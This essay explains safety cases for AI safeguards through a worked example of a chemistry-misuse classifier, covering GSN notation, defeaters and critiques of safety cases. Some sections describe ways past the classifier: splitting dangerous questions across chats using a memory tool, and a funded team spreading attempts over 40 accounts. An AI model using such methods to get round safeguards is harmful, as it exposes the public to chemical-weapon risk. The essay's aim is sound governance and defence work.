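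### A stronger successor

In June, version 3 scores 130. The experts now put an amateur's odds at 4 in 100, so expected attacks would be 12 × 0.005 × 0.04 = 0.0024 a year, and the company can't release the model under the old form. Barring people after 20 attempts would reduce the figure to just under the 0.001 limit, and barring them after ten would reduce it to about 0.0005. The company chooses ten and accepts that it will bar more chemistry students by mistake.

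It also has to decide which old evidence still counts. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings, calls this step assurance renewal and says the useful question is which certificates and test cases a change invalidates. There is still little direct evidence that software can answer this automatically for systems that update continuously.

For the chemistry company, the check that barred users stay barred carries over to version 3 if nobody has changed the account software. The red team has to run the 30,000 attacks again, because the classifier reads the model's replies as well as the requests, and version 3 words its replies differently. Version 2 can stay on sale meanwhile, under its own form.

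### A new tool

The product team then wants to add a memory tool that lets the model keep notes between chats. The classifier would still scan every message, so testing it with the planted requests wouldn't reveal a problem. But with the tool, an attacker could split one dangerous question into harmless pieces and ask them on different days. The release manager stops the launch because the form lists "no memory between chats".

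When the red team splits its requests this way, one in 50 gets through. An amateur with 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of success. With ten amateurs and odds of 1 in 100, the expected number of attacks would be about 0.064 a year, or 64 times the promised limit.

The company changes the classifier to read the saved notes too. It misses three of 30,000 new tests, or one in 10,000, but the 95% upper bound is about one in 3,900, so the result doesn't support the number on the form. The company keeps the memory tool off until it has a better classifier or lowers the number of attempts again.

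### An attacker outside the form

In July the security team finds 40 accounts paid for from the same source. Together they have made 1,800 attempts, but no account has reached 50. The company's claim is still true, because the form excludes anyone with several accounts. But there is about a 16% chance that the funded team behind the accounts already has an answer. If a funded team with an answer has a 1 in 10 chance of carrying out an attack, this team adds 0.016 expected attacks, which is 16 times the yearly limit.

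Within a day, the head of security bans the accounts and starts requiring proof of identity for advanced chemistry. In the 30-day review, the company considers moving such teams to the list of included threats but finds that it can't, because even if identity checks limited a team to five accounts, its 250 attempts would result in about 0.0025 expected attacks.

The exclusion therefore stays, but the entry also has to name the measure that deals with funded teams, and that measure needs its own form. This is because an exclusion only warns readers that they can't rely on this safeguard against the excluded threat. If no other safeguard covers that threat, someone senior has to explicitly accept the risk or withdraw the product.

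### Notations for the argument

The form summarises an argument, but reviewers need to see the argument itself. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a common way to draw one. Feakins and colleagues report that by 2014 three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), each claim is called a goal and drawn as a rectangle. Arrows lead down from it to smaller goals, and finally to circles that refer to evidence. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) provides two elements that can be used to state an operating envelope. Context elements "define or constrain the scope" of a claim. For the classifier, they would give the model version, the deployment conditions and the excluded threats. An assumption, drawn as an oval marked A,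 is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". For the classifier, one example is that no more than 12 amateurs try each year.

Both elements apply to the whole argument below the goal they belong to. A writer therefore doesn't have to repeat "no memory between chats" beside each test, and a reviewer who finds a test run under other conditions knows that it may not support the claim. Writing these limits down also helps engineers see what a change affects. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* notes that many existing safety cases leave their assumptions implicit, so engineers have to work this out themselves.

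Writers should use the assumption oval sparingly. The company can test the statement "The classifier runs on every account", so it belongs in a rectangle with a daily test beneath it, rather than an oval. The same statement turned out to be false on Anthropic's contractors' platforms.

GSN's core elements don't include a trigger, a watcher or a deadline, so the second table has to accompany the diagram.

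#### Recording doubts

A defeater is a recorded reason why an argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a tester getting ten dangerous answers in an afternoon. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the discovery that all the testers wrote in English. The company would have to repair the classifier to address the rebutting defeater and run more tests to address the undercutting one. In GSN, a dashed arrow marks a challenge, and a cross marks whatever the challenge has defeated.

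The Assurance 2.0 method requires engineers to search actively for defeaters. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), also tells them to write counterclaims, and even whole opposing cases, to reduce bias.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for recording the results. Its review of 46 papers found that many published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." The card has fields for the affected claim, the event that would activate the defeater, the setting in which it applies, the monitoring, and the remaining risk. One example is a drone that combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. The safety argument rested on the assumption that extra sensors add protection, but the card records that badly calibrated sensors can reinforce one another's errors.

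Small doubts about each part of a safety argument can add up to a large doubt about the whole. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a seven-part fragment of an argument that a model can't help hackers. Being 95% confident in the whole fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the whole fragment would be only about 70%. These figures assume that the parts are independent and that all of them must hold. Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might give more confidence. That is a good reason for the chemistry company not to rely on its classifier alone.

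#### Dynamic safety cases

In 2024, Cârlan and co-authors proposed using software to help keep a frontier AI safety case up to date. Their system links machine-checkable arguments to safety performance indicators, the measurements that makers of automated vehicles use. For example, if the weekly red-team count exceeded its threshold, the software would flag every claim that depends on the miss rate.

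*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea by pointing out that a company using another firm's model may not know when that model changes. The company therefore can't rely on a version number and would need to run a fixed set of test requests every day.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, sets a demanding standard that a product's safety argument should never be invalid while the product is in service. The chemistry company's weekly test does not meet this standard, because it might take 11 weeks to notice a fivefold rise in misses. Gohar and colleagues add that automatic monitoring depends on triggers that somebody specified in advance. Software that counted misses would not have found the 40 linked accounts.

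### Confirmation bias and paper safety

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, many people wanted the American oil industry to adopt safety cases. Leveson studied them and opposed requiring them. In the mailing-list post *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Leveson first argues that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is, and reviewers have the same bias. Regulators can't be experts in every kind of argument a company might invent, and commercial secrecy keeps outsiders from checking. Leveson also notes that civil aviation, which has some of the best accident statistics, relies on prescriptive rules instead.

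A British example supports this criticism. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, a review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers", as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins replied to critics including Leveson. They reject some objections because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Habli also co-wrote the 2026 critique of frontier AI safety cases, in which he and his co-authors object that AI researchers do mostly make their safety arguments at the end. The premise he rejected for older industries is therefore much closer to the truth for AI, which makes Leveson's objection stronger there.

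Feakins and colleagues compare AI with aircraft engines. Engineers fire birds into an engine before release, but the engine is safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design. An AI developer that reports only failed attacks on a finished model has done the equivalent of the bird test. The chemistry company could strengthen its evidence by recording earlier decisions, such as removing papers on nerve agents from the training data. With those papers removed, a miss by the classifier would probably do less harm.

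They also recommend keeping a log of hazards and naming an owner for the remaining risk. The company should add the owner's name beside the 0.0009. They warn against turning safety cases into fixed standards, and that warning applies to any form, including this one, because a regulator could check that every box is filled in without checking whether the entries are true.

Opposing cases are probably the best available remedy for bias, especially if outsiders write them. Barrett and colleagues recommend hiring external challengers to find flaws. The company could pay one to argue that the classifier will fail before August, and ask for a first draft before sharing the company's own evidence. Similarly, METR's separate checklist exposed an assumption missing from Anthropic's thirteen conditions. A company can still cheat by recording many trivial doubts and omitting the serious ones, which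 Gohar and colleagues call defeater hacking.

### Objections to the limits themselves

#### Open-ended use

Lee and colleagues argue that older safety cases rely on well-specified boundaries, whereas a general-purpose model's behaviour varies with prompts, further training and the software around it. Nobody could list everything people will ask, but the form covers only one safeguard and one kind of harm, and the company controls most of the conditions listed on it, including the tools and the number of attempts. Designers of automated vehicles likewise define an operational design domain without listing everything that might happen on a road.

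Some conditions hold only if the company enforces them. The company tested the safeguard in 12 languages, but users will write in others. It can have the model decline advanced chemistry questions in the untested languages, though honest users who speak them would also be refused. If the company won't accept that, it has to test more languages or admit that its claim doesn't cover some of its users.

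#### Help for attackers

Publishing a limit helps attackers only if they can exploit it. "The classifier does not cover memory" is harmless while the memory tool is off. "We bar accounts after 50 attempts" is more useful to an attacker, who learns when to open another account. A company could publish the conditions it enforces and those that customers must meet, and give regulators and outside reviewers the full statement. The exclusion for people with several accounts is a hard case. Customers and officials should know that the classifier doesn't stop funded teams, but they don't need to know how the company links accounts.

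#### False precision

Boeing estimated that the batteries of its 787 would fail once every ten million flight hours. Leveson recounts that two failures occurred in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the expected rate. Leveson would rather ask whether an assumption could plausibly fail during a system's lifetime than estimate how likely that is.

Readers should be similarly suspicious of the chemistry company's figure of 0.0009. The limit on attempts is a setting and the miss rate is measured, but the number of amateurs and their odds are judgements. With the other numbers at their limits, 14 amateurs instead of 12 would make the claim false, and estimates of this kind can be wrong by far more than that. The form should mark which numbers are judgements, and nobody should treat the total as a forecast.

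Comparisons are more reliable. The memory tool would have made attacks more than 100 times as likely, and that ratio doesn't depend on the number or skill of the amateurs. Without numbers, the release manager would have known only that the tool made things worse.

#### Lines that nobody crosses

A developer can set its limits so loosely that it never has to act, or move them when it gets close to reaching them. Before the 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, one of the worst industrial accidents in history, staff turned off the refrigeration that kept a dangerous chemical cool. Someone then raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning.

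A limit that nobody crosses may still be a good one, as with reactor safety limits. It should be judged by how much risk the developer would be running at the limit, which a reader can work out from the margin field. If the company barred people only after 400 attempts, the total would be about 0.007 a year, seven times what it promised. A dishonest company could still hide this by assuming fewer amateurs, so companies should also publish every earlier version of the form, with reasons for each change.

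#### Failures that nobody listed

Leveson describes a trial at a drinking-water plant in which a structured search found 43 warning signs. Staff had been using only six of them, and managers thought 14 of the 43 were important enough to add to their safety system. A careful search can evidently improve a list a great deal without showing that the list is complete.

Two entries on the chemistry company's form apply even if nobody foresaw the failure. The first ends the claim on 31 August, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The second suspends the claim at once if there is a harmful answer that nobody can explain. The second works only if somebody sees and reports the answer, so the company also needs staff to read a random sample of the chats that the classifier allowed.
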